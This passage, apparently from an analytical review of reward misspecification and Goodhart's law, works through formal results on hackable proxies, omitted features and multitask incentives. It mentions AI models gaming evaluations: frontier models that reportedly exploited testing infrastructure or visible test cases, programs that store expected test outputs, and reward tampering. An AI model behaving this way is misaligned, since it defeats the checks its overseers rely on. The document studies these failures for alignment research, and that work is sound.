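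Wang and colleagues could reply that the evaluator overrates e because it ignores some feature of e. That is possible, but compression would then have to mean ignoring features instead of giving equal scores, and errors of weighting would still need a separate explanation. Wang and colleagues themselves use such an error to explain padded answers, arguing that the reward model weights the qualities of an answer imperfectly and gives length too much weight because it is easy to represent.

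The survey calls reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimisation under information bottlenecks, but it reports no experiment that tests the hypothesis. *SpecBench* (2026) later provided some evidence about amplification. As coding agents took more steps, the gap between their success on the proxy task and the real task grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. This result is consistent with the hypothesis, but also with almost any theory in which a longer search finds more of an evaluator's mistakes.

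A direct test would keep the amount of optimisation fixed, vary how many features the evaluator uses, and judge the results by an independent standard. The evidence on co-adaptation is mixed. The survey cites research in which repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed the decline in quality, but each round helped less than the last. This suggests that retraining removes some blind spots and probably leaves others.

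### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask a more exact question: could improving the proxy score ever make things worse? Let *J*ᵤ(π) be the expected total of the true reward when a system follows policy π, and let *J*ₚ(π) be the expected total of the proxy. The pair of rewards is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

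*J*ₚ(π) < *J*ₚ(π′) and *J*ᵤ(π) > *J*ᵤ(π′)

The proxy and the true reward are *unhackable* if no switch from one policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. A proxy is a *simplification* of the true reward if it never reverses a ranking, keeps every tie, and ties at least one pair of policies that differ in true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The numbers give the value of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order:

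| True reward | Proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable |

Leaving out the kitchen is safe in the top row, since no change in which rooms are cleaned raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Leaving out the bedroom as well is unsafe. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although cleaning two rooms is better than cleaning one. In the bottom two rows, the proxy gives every room the same value, which works unless the kitchen is worth more than the attic and bedroom combined. Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a proxy can safely omit things if, together, they matter less than any single thing it includes.

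Only the proxy in the third row is a simplification under their definition. The proxy in the top row doesn't qualify because it breaks a tie, scoring cleaning the attic 1 and cleaning the kitchen 0 when the two are equally valuable. Leaving out a feature is the most obvious way to simplify an objective, but it may not count as a simplification under this definition, even where it is safe.

The top row is also safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it could instead clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 0. Cleaning only the attic, with a probability of one half, has a true value of 0.5 and a proxy score of 0.5 on average. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the same pair of rewards is now hackable. As with the coin toss between flights, a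 score that correctly ranks outcomes that are sure to happen can misrank gambles.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost any two rewards are hackable on a set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it. Two rewards are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

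A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other. An open set of policies allows small changes in every direction, including this one.

The theorem applies to the set of all policies that may act at random, because that set contains an open set. The same is true of the nearly deterministic policies and of the policies within a small distance of the best possible score, so a designer can't avoid the result by considering only good policies. The theorem does not apply to a finite set, such as all the deterministic policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite set with at least two policies that behave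 differently always has some proxy that is unhackable, isn't constant and differs from the true ranking, though the proof doesn't show that such a proxy would be useful.

Language models fall between these cases. They sample words from a probability distribution, so they aren't deterministic. But a model has far fewer parameters than there are possible conversations, so it can't vary its behaviour in each one independently. The policies it can represent therefore contain no open set, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite policy sets without open subsets, some of which allow simplifications. They still expect learned rewards to be "almost certainly hackable". This is plausible, because a single reversed pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

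Calling a proxy hackable is also a much weaker claim than calling it harmful, because the definition counts every reversed pair, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find it. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable partly because the robot would score badly if it solved climate change and left the dishes dirty, even though that would be better for everyone. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that later work should weight reversed pairs by how likely an optimiser is to find them.

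### Related failures

A system can pursue the wrong goal even when its reward is right. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that earns 1 for reaching a door, in training mazes where every door is red. In training, heading for doors earns the same reward as heading for red things. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go to the red objects instead.

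Researchers now usually call this goal misgeneralisation. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish *outer alignment*, a match between the training objective and what the programmers intend, from *inner alignment*, a match between the trained system's goal and its training objective. Misspecification is a failure of outer alignment.

Scoring the bad behaviour with the reward shows whether the reward is at fault. It is at fault when a program gets full marks by merely storing the expected outputs of five tests, but not when an agent walks to a red ball, which earns 0.

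A reward model is itself trained, so it can generalise badly to new kinds of answer. When it does, the language model trained on its scores gets a misspecified objective.

*Reward tampering* means corrupting the process that produces the reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the score. Some researchers separate it from hacks that leave this process alone. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking and find the boundary imprecise, because a reward could in principle penalise tampering if the system's description of the world included the effects. In the terms used here, the condition of the scoring equipment is one more feature that most proxies leave out.

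*Side effects are changes that a system causes on the way to its goal*, such as the box-carrying robot knocking over the vase. An omission from the objective can do harm through side effects, but misspecification can also occur without them, as when a system fabricates a proof that has the right final answer. A side effect doesn't always indicate a bad objective, since a good one would accept a broken vase if the boxes were urgent enough.

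### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. These mechanisms describe how optimisation causes a proxy to diverge from a goal, whereas subset, tradeoff and correlated proxies differ in what they contain.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because a proxy differs from the goal, so selecting for a high score partly selects for the difference between them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the proxy as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the goal and ξ is an error. If both follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and equal variance, an outcome that scores *m* has an average true value of *m*/2. High scores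 then overestimate the true value, but a higher score still means a better outcome on average. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are more common than extreme true values. The highest-scoring outcomes then owe their scores mostly to error, and among them a higher score goes with a lower true value.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were related. Height helps in basketball among people of ordinary build, but a player nearly nine feet tall might have difficulty running. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply as the system scales up.

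*Causal* Goodhart occurs when changing the proxy doesn't change the goal, as when answers get longer without becoming more informative. *Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone manipulates the proxy, as the rat farmers of Hanoi did. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) says adversarial behaviour was unlikely in its experiments because the models weren't capable enough, and that its results might not hold for models that are. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a report by the evaluation organisation METR in which more recent frontier models exploited the testing infrastructure or visible test cases instead of completing the task.

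A symptom rarely shows which mechanism caused it. If a model's answers get longer during training while their quality falls, the reward model may have overrated some long answers by chance, training may have moved past the lengths at which its scores were reliable, or length may never have caused quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts that the causal version will look much like the regressional one in its measurements. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore treat the four categories as candidate explanations, each of which needs evidence of its own mechanism. To test the causal version for length, a researcher could pad a random sample of answers without adding content. Higher scores from the reward model, with no improvement seen by independent judges, would support it.

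## Why features left out of the objective get sacrificed

The traveller had to leave a suitcase at home for two reasons. The instruction did not mention suitcases, so the proxy would have ranked Flight A just as high if it had included a suitcase at the same price. And carrying suitcases costs airlines money, so the cheapest fares tend to exclude them.

A feature that a proxy leaves out could improve, get worse or stay the same while a system optimises the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model in which every omitted feature gets as bad as it can. The model is simple enough that we can see which assumption causes this.

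### A model with limited resources

Each outcome in the model has *L* features. The full objective *U* rises when any feature rises and the others stay the same, so a feature might be quietness, but not noise. The proxy is a subset proxy, which depends on only *J* of the features and rises with each of those.

Resources are limited, so not every outcome is possible. An outcome *z* is feasible only if its cost *c*(*z*) ≤ 0. Cost rises with every feature, including those left out of the objective, so improving any feature uses up part of a shared budget and letting any feature get worse frees part of it. Each feature *i* also has a lower bound *b*ᵢ. For instance, a list of recommended videos can't be less diverse than one video repeated. All three functions are continuous, so a small enough change in the outcome makes only a small change in cost or value.

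The optimiser starts from a feasible outcome and moves through others until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing else about how the optimiser works, so their results cover any search or training method that eventually approaches that value. Their model leaves out chance, which Neth suggests adding by treating each feature as an expected value, but he notes that the full objective then can't depend on how the features vary together.

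### Unmentioned features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 states that if the optimiser's path converges to an outcome *z\**, every unmentioned feature *k* is at its lower bound there:

*z\**ₖ = *b*ₖ

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimiser has pushed a recommender system's advertising revenue as high as it can go, but the diversity of the recommendations, which the proxy ignores, is still above its lower bound. Making the recommendations slightly less diverse wouldn't change the proxy score, but it would free some resources, because resource use increases with every feature. Resource use is also continuous, so the freed resources would allow at least a small increase in revenue, which would raise the proxy score. This contradicts the assumption that revenue was already as high as it could go.

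This proof doesn't use *U*, so the theorem also covers correlated proxies, as Neth points out. For example, if answer length and informativeness compete for the same resources, optimising length drives informativeness to its minimum, however strongly the two were correlated beforehand.

For the same reason, the theorem can't show that the final outcome is bad, and Neth gives a case where it isn't. Two features share a budget, *x* + *y* ≤ 5, and the full objective is *U* = *x* + 2*y*. Maximising *y* alone drives *x* to its lower bound. If that bound is 0, the optimiser ends at (0, 5), where *U* is 10, the highest feasible value. A unit of budget adds twice as much to *U* when spent on *y*, so someone who knew the full objective would also spend everything on *y*.

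### The recommender example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the harmful case with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue (*A*), the quality of people's engagement (*B*), the diversity of the content (*C*) and the well-being of the community (*D*). Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The full objective adds up the four features. Users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen restrict the sum of their squares:

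*U* = *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*

*A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² ≤ 100

The designers use *A* + *B* as the proxy. Suppose that the system starts with little revenue but plenty of diversity and well-being, at (2, 2, 6, 6), and that no feature can fall below zero. One route to the proxy's maximum passes through these outcomes:

| *A* | *B* | *C* | *D* | Proxy | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
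| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises at every step, while *U* gains 4 and then loses nearly 6. At (5, 5, 5, 5), a small gain in *A* and *B* requires an equal loss in *C* and *D*, but at (7, 7, 1, 1) the loss is seven times the gain. Between the last two rows, the proxy gains 0.14 while *C* and *D* fall to zero.

Measuring different features in this example wouldn't help, even if they were humane rather than commercial. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of features as the proxy, and *U* eventually fell below its starting value each time. If the designers added up diversity and well-being instead, the system would end with no revenue, no meaningful engagement and the same total of 14.14.

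The example fits the model's assumptions only for values of zero or more. The square of a negative number is positive, so lowering diversity from 0 to −1 would use budget instead of freeing it. Even if negative values were possible, maximising *A* + *B* would still give *C* = *D* = 0, with *U* at 14.14.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which optimising a proxy can cost any amount whatever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation *u-costly* if the full objective ends at or below the number *u* whenever the proxy tends to its highest feasible value. (If the proxy keeps returning towards that value without settling there, the full objective only has to keep returning to *u* or lower.) With *U* and *c* as described above, the theorem states that these two claims are equivalent:

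1. For every number *u*, the set of outcomes with *c*(*z*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*z*) ≥ *u* is compact.
2. For every number *u*, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than *L* features, and every unmentioned feature *k*, there is some level *d* such that optimisation is *u*-costly if *b*ₖ is below *d*.

A set of points like these is compact if it contains its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. The first requirement holds here because *U* and *c* are continuous. The second means, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. Neth's example with *x* + *y* ≤ 5 fails the second requirement. The requirement ignores lower bounds, so *x* could fall to −1,000 while *y* rose to 1,005, and *U* would be 1,010. Continuing in that direction never makes the outcome impossible or worse than *u*.

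The case where *u* is −1,000 shows why compactness leads to unlimited loss. If the set of feasible outcomes with *U* of at least −1,000 is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. From there, slightly lowering a feature that the proxy omits frees resources to raise one that it includes. The resulting outcome has a higher proxy score, so it can't belong to the set, and its *U* must be below −1,000. An optimiser that gets close enough to the proxy's maximum must therefore leave the set too. The argument works only if the omitted feature can be lowered, which is why the theorem needs a low enough lower bound.

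Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some *u*, then some feature can rise or fall for ever while *U* stays at least *u*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this to construct a proxy that an optimiser can push to its limit while *U* keeps returning to *u* or higher. If the feature can rise for ever, the proxy is that feature.

They also show what kinds of objective and constraint make the sets compact. They define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the value gained per unit of budget spent on it:

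sensitivity of feature *i* = (∂*U*/∂*z*ᵢ) / (∂*c*/∂*z*ᵢ)

Their Proposition 1 states that the sets are compact if three conditions hold:

- Each feature's sensitivity never increases as the feature grows, and it tends to zero.
- *U* and *c* are both sums of separate terms, one for each feature.
- The extra cost of a feature, ∂*c*/∂*z*ᵢ, never drops below some fixed positive amount.

The first condition covers both diminishing returns and rising costs. In the recommender example, the sensitivity of a feature is 1 divided by twice its value. At (7, 7, 1, 1), a unit of budget adds about 0.07 to *U* if it goes to revenue and 0.5 if it goes to diversity, but optimising the proxy still moves budget to revenue.

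### Neth's two objections

Neth doubts that Theorem 2 explains why proxies fail in practice. The first objection is that the theorem shows only that *U* would end very low if some omitted feature could fall far enough, which may not be possible. It doesn't show that *U* ends below where it began.

Neth's example has two features, such as happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), both with a lower bound of 0. The full objective is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and the constraint is

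2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Powers of two keep shrinking as the exponent falls below zero, so this constraint satisfies the model's assumptions for negative values too, and compactness holds. The best feasible outcome is about (3.32, 3.32), where *U* is 6.64. Maximising happiness alone leads to about (4.25, 0), where *U* is 4.25.

This is a clear loss from (3, 3), where *U* is 6, but a small gain from (2, 2), where *U* is 4. An optimiser starting at (2, 2) might pass through (4, 2), where *U* is 6, before trading away all the beauty for another 0.25 of happiness. So it can end with a higher *U* than it started with and still have done harm in that final trade.

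The final value of *U* depends heavily on how far beauty can fall:

| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final *U* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Reducing beauty from −5 to −10 raises happiness by only about 0.002, but the optimiser does it anyway because beauty isn't in its objective. Starting from (2, 2), people end up worse off only if beauty can fall below about −0.26.

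Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list the low bound as one of the theorem's two key criteria, so Neth's objection applies to readings of the theorem that omit it. Whether the criterion holds depends on the feature. The diversity of a video list has an obvious minimum, but there may be no obvious limit to the harm the list can do to its viewers.

The second objection is that compactness rules out any full objective with a worst possible value. Suppose that *U* can never fall below 0. Requiring *U* ≥ 0 then excludes nothing, and what remains is every outcome with *c*(*z*) ≤ 0. That set stretches downwards for ever, so it isn't compact. Neth replaces *x* + *y* with a function that always lies between 0 and 1:

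*U* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* + *y*)))

This ranks all the outcomes as before, so the best outcome is the same. The proxy still leads to (4.25, 0), but compactness fails. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions cause problems of their own in decisions under uncertainty.

This objection is stronger against the use of Theorem 2 than against the theorem itself. The theorem concerns arbitrarily large losses, which can't occur if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. But people deciding whether to use a proxy mainly want to know whether it will leave them worse off, and rescaling *U* doesn't change the answer.

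### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth answers that question by combining Theorem 1 with a different condition, of which there is a weaker and a stronger version:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible outcome that maximises the full objective, some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound at the start, and every feasible outcome with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the start.

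By Theorem 1, if an optimiser settles, every feature left out of its objective ends up at its minimum. This outcome is not the best available if Minimal Balance holds, and it is worse than doing nothing if Actual Balance holds.

In the happiness and beauty example, Minimal Balance holds because the best outcome has a beauty of 3.32. Actual Balance holds when starting from (3, 3), since no outcome without beauty has a *U* above 4.25, but it fails when starting from (2, 2). Neth measures two kinds of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is how far the *U* of the final outcome falls below that of the best one, which is about 2.4 here. *Actual proxy loss* is how far it falls below that of the starting point, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). Measuring and maximising the full objective would be worthwhile if doing so lowered *U* by less than 2.4.

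These conditions also require less of the full objective than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which outcomes are best, and Actual Balance only on how outcomes rank. Neth notes that this ranking can be incomplete, so some options can be on a par, in Chang's sense, provided that losing the feature is definitely worse than the status quo.

Neth finds both conditions plausible. In one example, a university department maximises its number of publications. It might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them, but no number of papers would make up for a complete lack of significance. Neth also compares the features to parties bargaining over a fixed sum, and doubts that the best settlement would leave every party absent from the negotiation with nothing.

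The comparison is only suggestive, because some features should get nothing. A newspaper that optimised for readership might sacrifice both its accuracy and its choice of typeface, but only the loss of accuracy would matter much. Even for important features, Actual Balance is a demanding condition, because it requires that no gain elsewhere could compensate for losing the feature. This is less likely to hold when the starting point is poor. For example, a town with too little food might sensibly give up its parks to grow some.

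Actual Balance also comes close to assuming the conclusion that people end up worse off. Under it, minimising a certain feature would leave people worse off than they are now, and by Theorem 1, optimisation will minimise that feature. Theorem 1 is still informative, since it isn't obvious that leaving a feature out of a proxy would reduce it at all. But whether people end up worse off depends on facts about particular features, which a general theorem can't establish.

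All these results concern where optimisation ends, not how fast features fall. A system that stops early may never get near the minimum. Neth adds that events outside the optimiser's control might also keep a system from getting there, although it would be unwise to count on them.

### Extreme values and ordinary targets

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, said that features left out of the objective "often" go to extremes. Theorem 1 gives conditions under which they always do. Where those conditions don't hold, Russell's claim needs other support.

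*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* quotes Russell's remark and appeals to the fundamental theorem of linear programming. When a weighted sum of features has a maximum under linear constraints, the theorem guarantees that at least one corner of the feasible set attains it. This also applies to the full objective if that is a weighted sum. For example, if *x* + *y* ≤ 5 and neither *x* nor *y* can be negative, the proxy *y* and the full objective *x* + 2*y* are both highest at the corner (0, 5). So an extreme outcome isn't necessarily bad, and the theorem doesn't show that the proxy and the full objective have different best corners.

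Russell's claim is also less obvious for proxies that aim at an ordinary amount. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, more of a mentioned feature always raises the proxy, so resources taken from an unmentioned feature can always be put to use. But many instructions specify a fixed amount. Suppose a system runs a bakery whose owner wants 500 loaves a day. If *v* is the number of loaves made each day, the proxy could be −(*v* − 500)², which is highest at exactly 500. The bakery can make 500 loaves by ordinary methods, so the system seems to have no reason to sacrifice anything else.

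This changes once ovens can break down and deliveries can arrive late. The expected score then has two parts:

E[−(*v* − 500)²] = −(E[*v*] − 500)² − Var(*v*)

The first part is zero if the bakery averages 500 loaves. The second depends on how much production varies from day to day. With a standard deviation of 20 loaves, the expected score is −400, and with a standard deviation of 1 it is −1. The proxy therefore rewards extreme reliability, even though the output target is ordinary. Reducing the variation that much might take spare ovens, a warehouse of flour and drivers on permanent standby, all paid for with money the owner wanted for other things.

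Giving full marks for anything between 480 and 520 loaves would make this less severe. But the system could still use up more and more resources to raise the probability of landing in that range from 99% to 99.9% and beyond. The proxy would also need to stop rewarding extra reliability at some point.

### Paying for work that is easy to measure

Economists had described employees diverting effort in a similar way decades earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several tasks, or one task with several aspects, when the employer can't measure all of them. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills in favour of the basic skills tested. Paying factory workers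 for each item they make can similarly lead them to neglect quality or mistreat the machines.

In a model with only one task, pay affects only how hard people work. With several, it also affects how they divide their attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate of pay, α, for a measured task when a second task can't be measured. If the worker doesn't mind risk, or the measurement is exact, their formula reduces to

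α = *v*₁ − *v*₂ · *k*₁₂ / *k*₂₂

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the values to the employer of a little extra effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *k*₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task raises the cost to the worker of further effort on the other, and *k*₂₂ is how fast the cost of the unmeasured task rises with the effort spent on it. The tasks are *substitutes* if *k*₁₂ is positive and *complements* if it is negative. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the same distinction and places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in the same family of theories.

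Let *v*₁, *v*₂ and *k*₂₂ all equal 1. The best rate of pay then depends only on how the tasks interact:

| *k*₁₂ | Relation between the tasks | Best rate of pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Substitutes | 0.5 |
| 0 | Independent | 1 |
| −0.5 | Complements | 1.5 |

In all three rows, the second task has the same value and cannot be measured. If the tasks are independent, the employer can ignore the unmeasured one when setting pay. If they are complements, rewarding the measured task encourages the other too, so the employer should pay more than the measured work alone is worth. The employer should pay less than that work is worth only if the tasks compete. If the unmeasured task were three times as valuable and *k*₁₂ were 0.5, the formula would give a rate of −0.5, a penalty for doing the measured work.

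In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case, a builder remodels someone's home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The builder can shift effort freely between speed and these other qualities, and the job is worthless to the owner if all the effort goes to speed. If the owner pays any bonus for speed, the builder puts all the effort there. With a fixed wage, the builder gains nothing from favouring speed or the other qualities, and is willing to divide the effort as the owner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so the builder still does some work for a fixed wage. They prove that a fixed wage is the best simple contract in this case, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

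They use this result to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include incentives for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. These incentives are common in commercial construction, where standardised work makes quality easier to specify and check. They acknowledge that the incentives may also be rare in remodelling because homeowners often change the design partway through, which would cancel a deadline.

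Other evidence about employment fits the theory. Research found that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food companies charge franchisees royalties of at most 10% of sales, so franchisees keep most of what they earn. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this difference to who owns the restaurant. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses money, but a salaried manager with a large sales bonus could let it decline at the company's expense.

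The fixed wage doesn't apply directly to AI. Habits, pride and an employer's instructions still guide a person on a fixed wage, but in reinforcement learning, a model would learn nothing from a reward that never varied.

### Effort divided by an AI agent

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. Their agent has limited effort to divide among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Each quality improves with effort, with diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it gave each evaluated quality the weight λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* and each unevaluated quality the weight (1 − λ)*w*, where *w* is what the quality is worth to the designer and *r* is its weight in the evaluation. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's aims, drives the agent's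 behaviour.

They prove that the agent puts less effort into every unevaluated quality than the designer would choose. The size of the shortfall depends on λ. Suppose that there are two qualities, that *w* and *r* are both 1, and that quality is the square root of effort. Out of 100 units of effort, the agent spends:

| λ | Effort on the evaluated quality | Effort on the other | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
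| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

Moderate reliance on the evaluation reduces total quality by only about 5%, although the second quality gets less than half the effort it should. The agent abandons the second quality only when λ reaches 1, which corresponds to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser. A language model that has learned something about what people want before the final stage of training is probably closer to the middle cases.

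Wang and Huang say no alignment researcher should deny their axioms, but their proof also assumes that effort spent on one quality improves only that quality. They acknowledge that this can be false. For instance, careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so coherence may improve even if the evaluation checks only accuracy. They argue, without proof, that such overlap reduces the neglect of unevaluated qualities but doesn't eliminate it as long as some of those qualities are imperfectly correlated with all the evaluated ones.

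They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents acquire more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 100 tools make 4,950, so an evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of the pairs. They reject the idea that a single overall score could cover everything, because one score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, but a single score can still depend on every quality. The harder problem is building an evaluator that can detect 4,950 kinds of interaction.

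### Competition for shared resources

When a proxy leaves out a feature, losing that feature does not lower the proxy score. Losing it raises the score if the feature also competes with something the proxy includes.

A change to the recommender example separates the two. Suppose that revenue and engagement quality have one budget and that diversity and well-being have another:

*A*² + *B*² ≤ 28 and *C*² + *D*² ≤ 72

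The system can still start at (2, 2, 6, 6), the two budgets still add up to 100, and the optimiser still maximises the proxy, *A* + *B*. But reducing diversity no longer frees any resources for revenue, so the central step in Theorem 1's proof fails. The optimiser can reach the proxy's maximum at about (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), where *U* is 19.5 instead of 14.1. The proxy still omits diversity and well-being, but optimising it no longer creates any pressure to reduce them.

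Omitted features are therefore sacrificed when they compete with the features in the objective, though this competition isn't always harmful. In Neth's case with *x* + 2*y*, the features competed and the sacrifice was worthwhile. Harm can also occur without omission. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, find conditions under which even a proxy that responds to every feature can be catastrophic.

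A feature left out of the objective is unprotected even when it doesn't compete with the features that are included. The box-carrying robot has no reason to touch a vase in the corner of the room, but it also has no reason to avoid knocking it over by accident. A vase in the robot's path is in more danger, because going round it takes time that the robot could spend carrying boxes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, as one remedy, holding unmentioned features fixed, which would prevent the system from sacrificing them to improve the features in its objective.

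A feature left out of the objective can also improve under optimisation. A recommender that often crashes earns little from advertising, so optimising revenue would tend to make it more reliable. But this lasts only as long as putting more resources into reliability brings in more revenue than putting them elsewhere.

For language models, the shared resource may be the length of an answer, the number of steps an agent can take, or what a model of a given size can learn. Some features exclude each other even with unlimited resources. An answer can't both endorse a user's mistake and correct it, so a reward for agreement works against honesty. Correct spelling takes almost nothing away from accuracy. If a score favoured agreement and ignored both honesty and spelling, training on it would therefore endanger honesty much more than spelling.

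## Why partial overlap looks like alignment

For the recommender that maximised advertising revenue and engagement quality, the full objective started at 16, rose to 20 halfway through, and ended at 14.14. Anyone who checked at the halfway point would have had good reason to think the proxy was working.

A proxy that covers part of the full objective can look sound for four reasons. The early gains may be real. The proxy and the full objective may rise and fall together in ordinary cases. Developers may test a system on the same features they trained it on. And human judges may approve work they can't check. Ruling out one of these reasons doesn't rule out the others.

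### Early gains are real

The recommender starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), which uses only 80 of its 100 units of budget. It can therefore raise revenue and engagement quality to about 3.74 each without reducing diversity or well-being. This first stage adds 3.5 points to both the proxy and the full objective. Moving from there to (5, 5, 5, 5) adds another 2.5 points to the proxy but only 0.5 to the full objective. If the recommender keeps optimising the proxy past that point, the full objective falls.

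A developer who measured both during the first stage would have found a perfect one-for-one relationship. The measurement would have been correct, but only for a system with resources to spare.

Most systems probably start with some waste of this kind. A language model that has only learned to predict text may ignore a question, so almost any reward for answering it will improve the model in most of the ways people care about. Neth describes the same pattern in a university department that counts publications. At first the count and the department's research success rise together. Later its members publish many variations on the same paper, and only the count keeps rising.

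Wang and colleagues say that in language models, too, high reward correlates with real quality early in training. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, which the evaluator scores less reliably.

### Correlation in ordinary cases

Suppose that the full objective is the sum of four features, *U* = *z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + *z*₄, and that the proxy is *P* = *z*₁ + *z*₂. The features vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The correlation between proxy and full objective is then

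covariance / (standard deviation of *P* × standard deviation of *U*) = 2 / (√2 × √4) ≈ 0.71

In general, a proxy that includes *k* of *n* such features has a correlation of √(*k*/*n*) with the full objective.

Choosing by this proxy helps because the omitted features are unrelated to the score. On average, they are equally good in high-scoring and low-scoring outcomes, so each extra unit of *P* brings one extra unit of *U*. If the features are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 100 outcomes is on average about 3.5 units better than a random one. Choosing by *U* itself would gain about 5.0 units, so a proxy that ignores half the features still gets 71% of the benefit.

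Now suppose a system produces outcomes instead of choosing among existing ones, and each unit it adds to the proxy takes *c* units away from the omitted features. The net gain per unit of proxy is 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.5, people gain half a unit, and if *c* is 1.5, they lose half a unit. The past correlation is 0.71 in both cases because it comes from outcomes that nobody had shaped to raise the score, so it contains no information about *c*.

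*c* can also change during optimisation. In the recommender, it is 0 while there is spare budget, reaches about 0.62 once that budget is used up, and then keeps rising.

Similarly, someone who studied 1,000 past flights might find that the cheap ones were tolerably comfortable. But airlines designed those flights for passengers who would notice discomfort. If most bookings came from assistants that looked only at price and arrival time, airlines would have a reason to design flights for the assistants instead.

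### Why crude measures predict well

Psychologists have found that even badly weighted measures can predict surprisingly well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to predict how faculty would later rate psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The predictions used a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's undergraduate university, all taken from their application.

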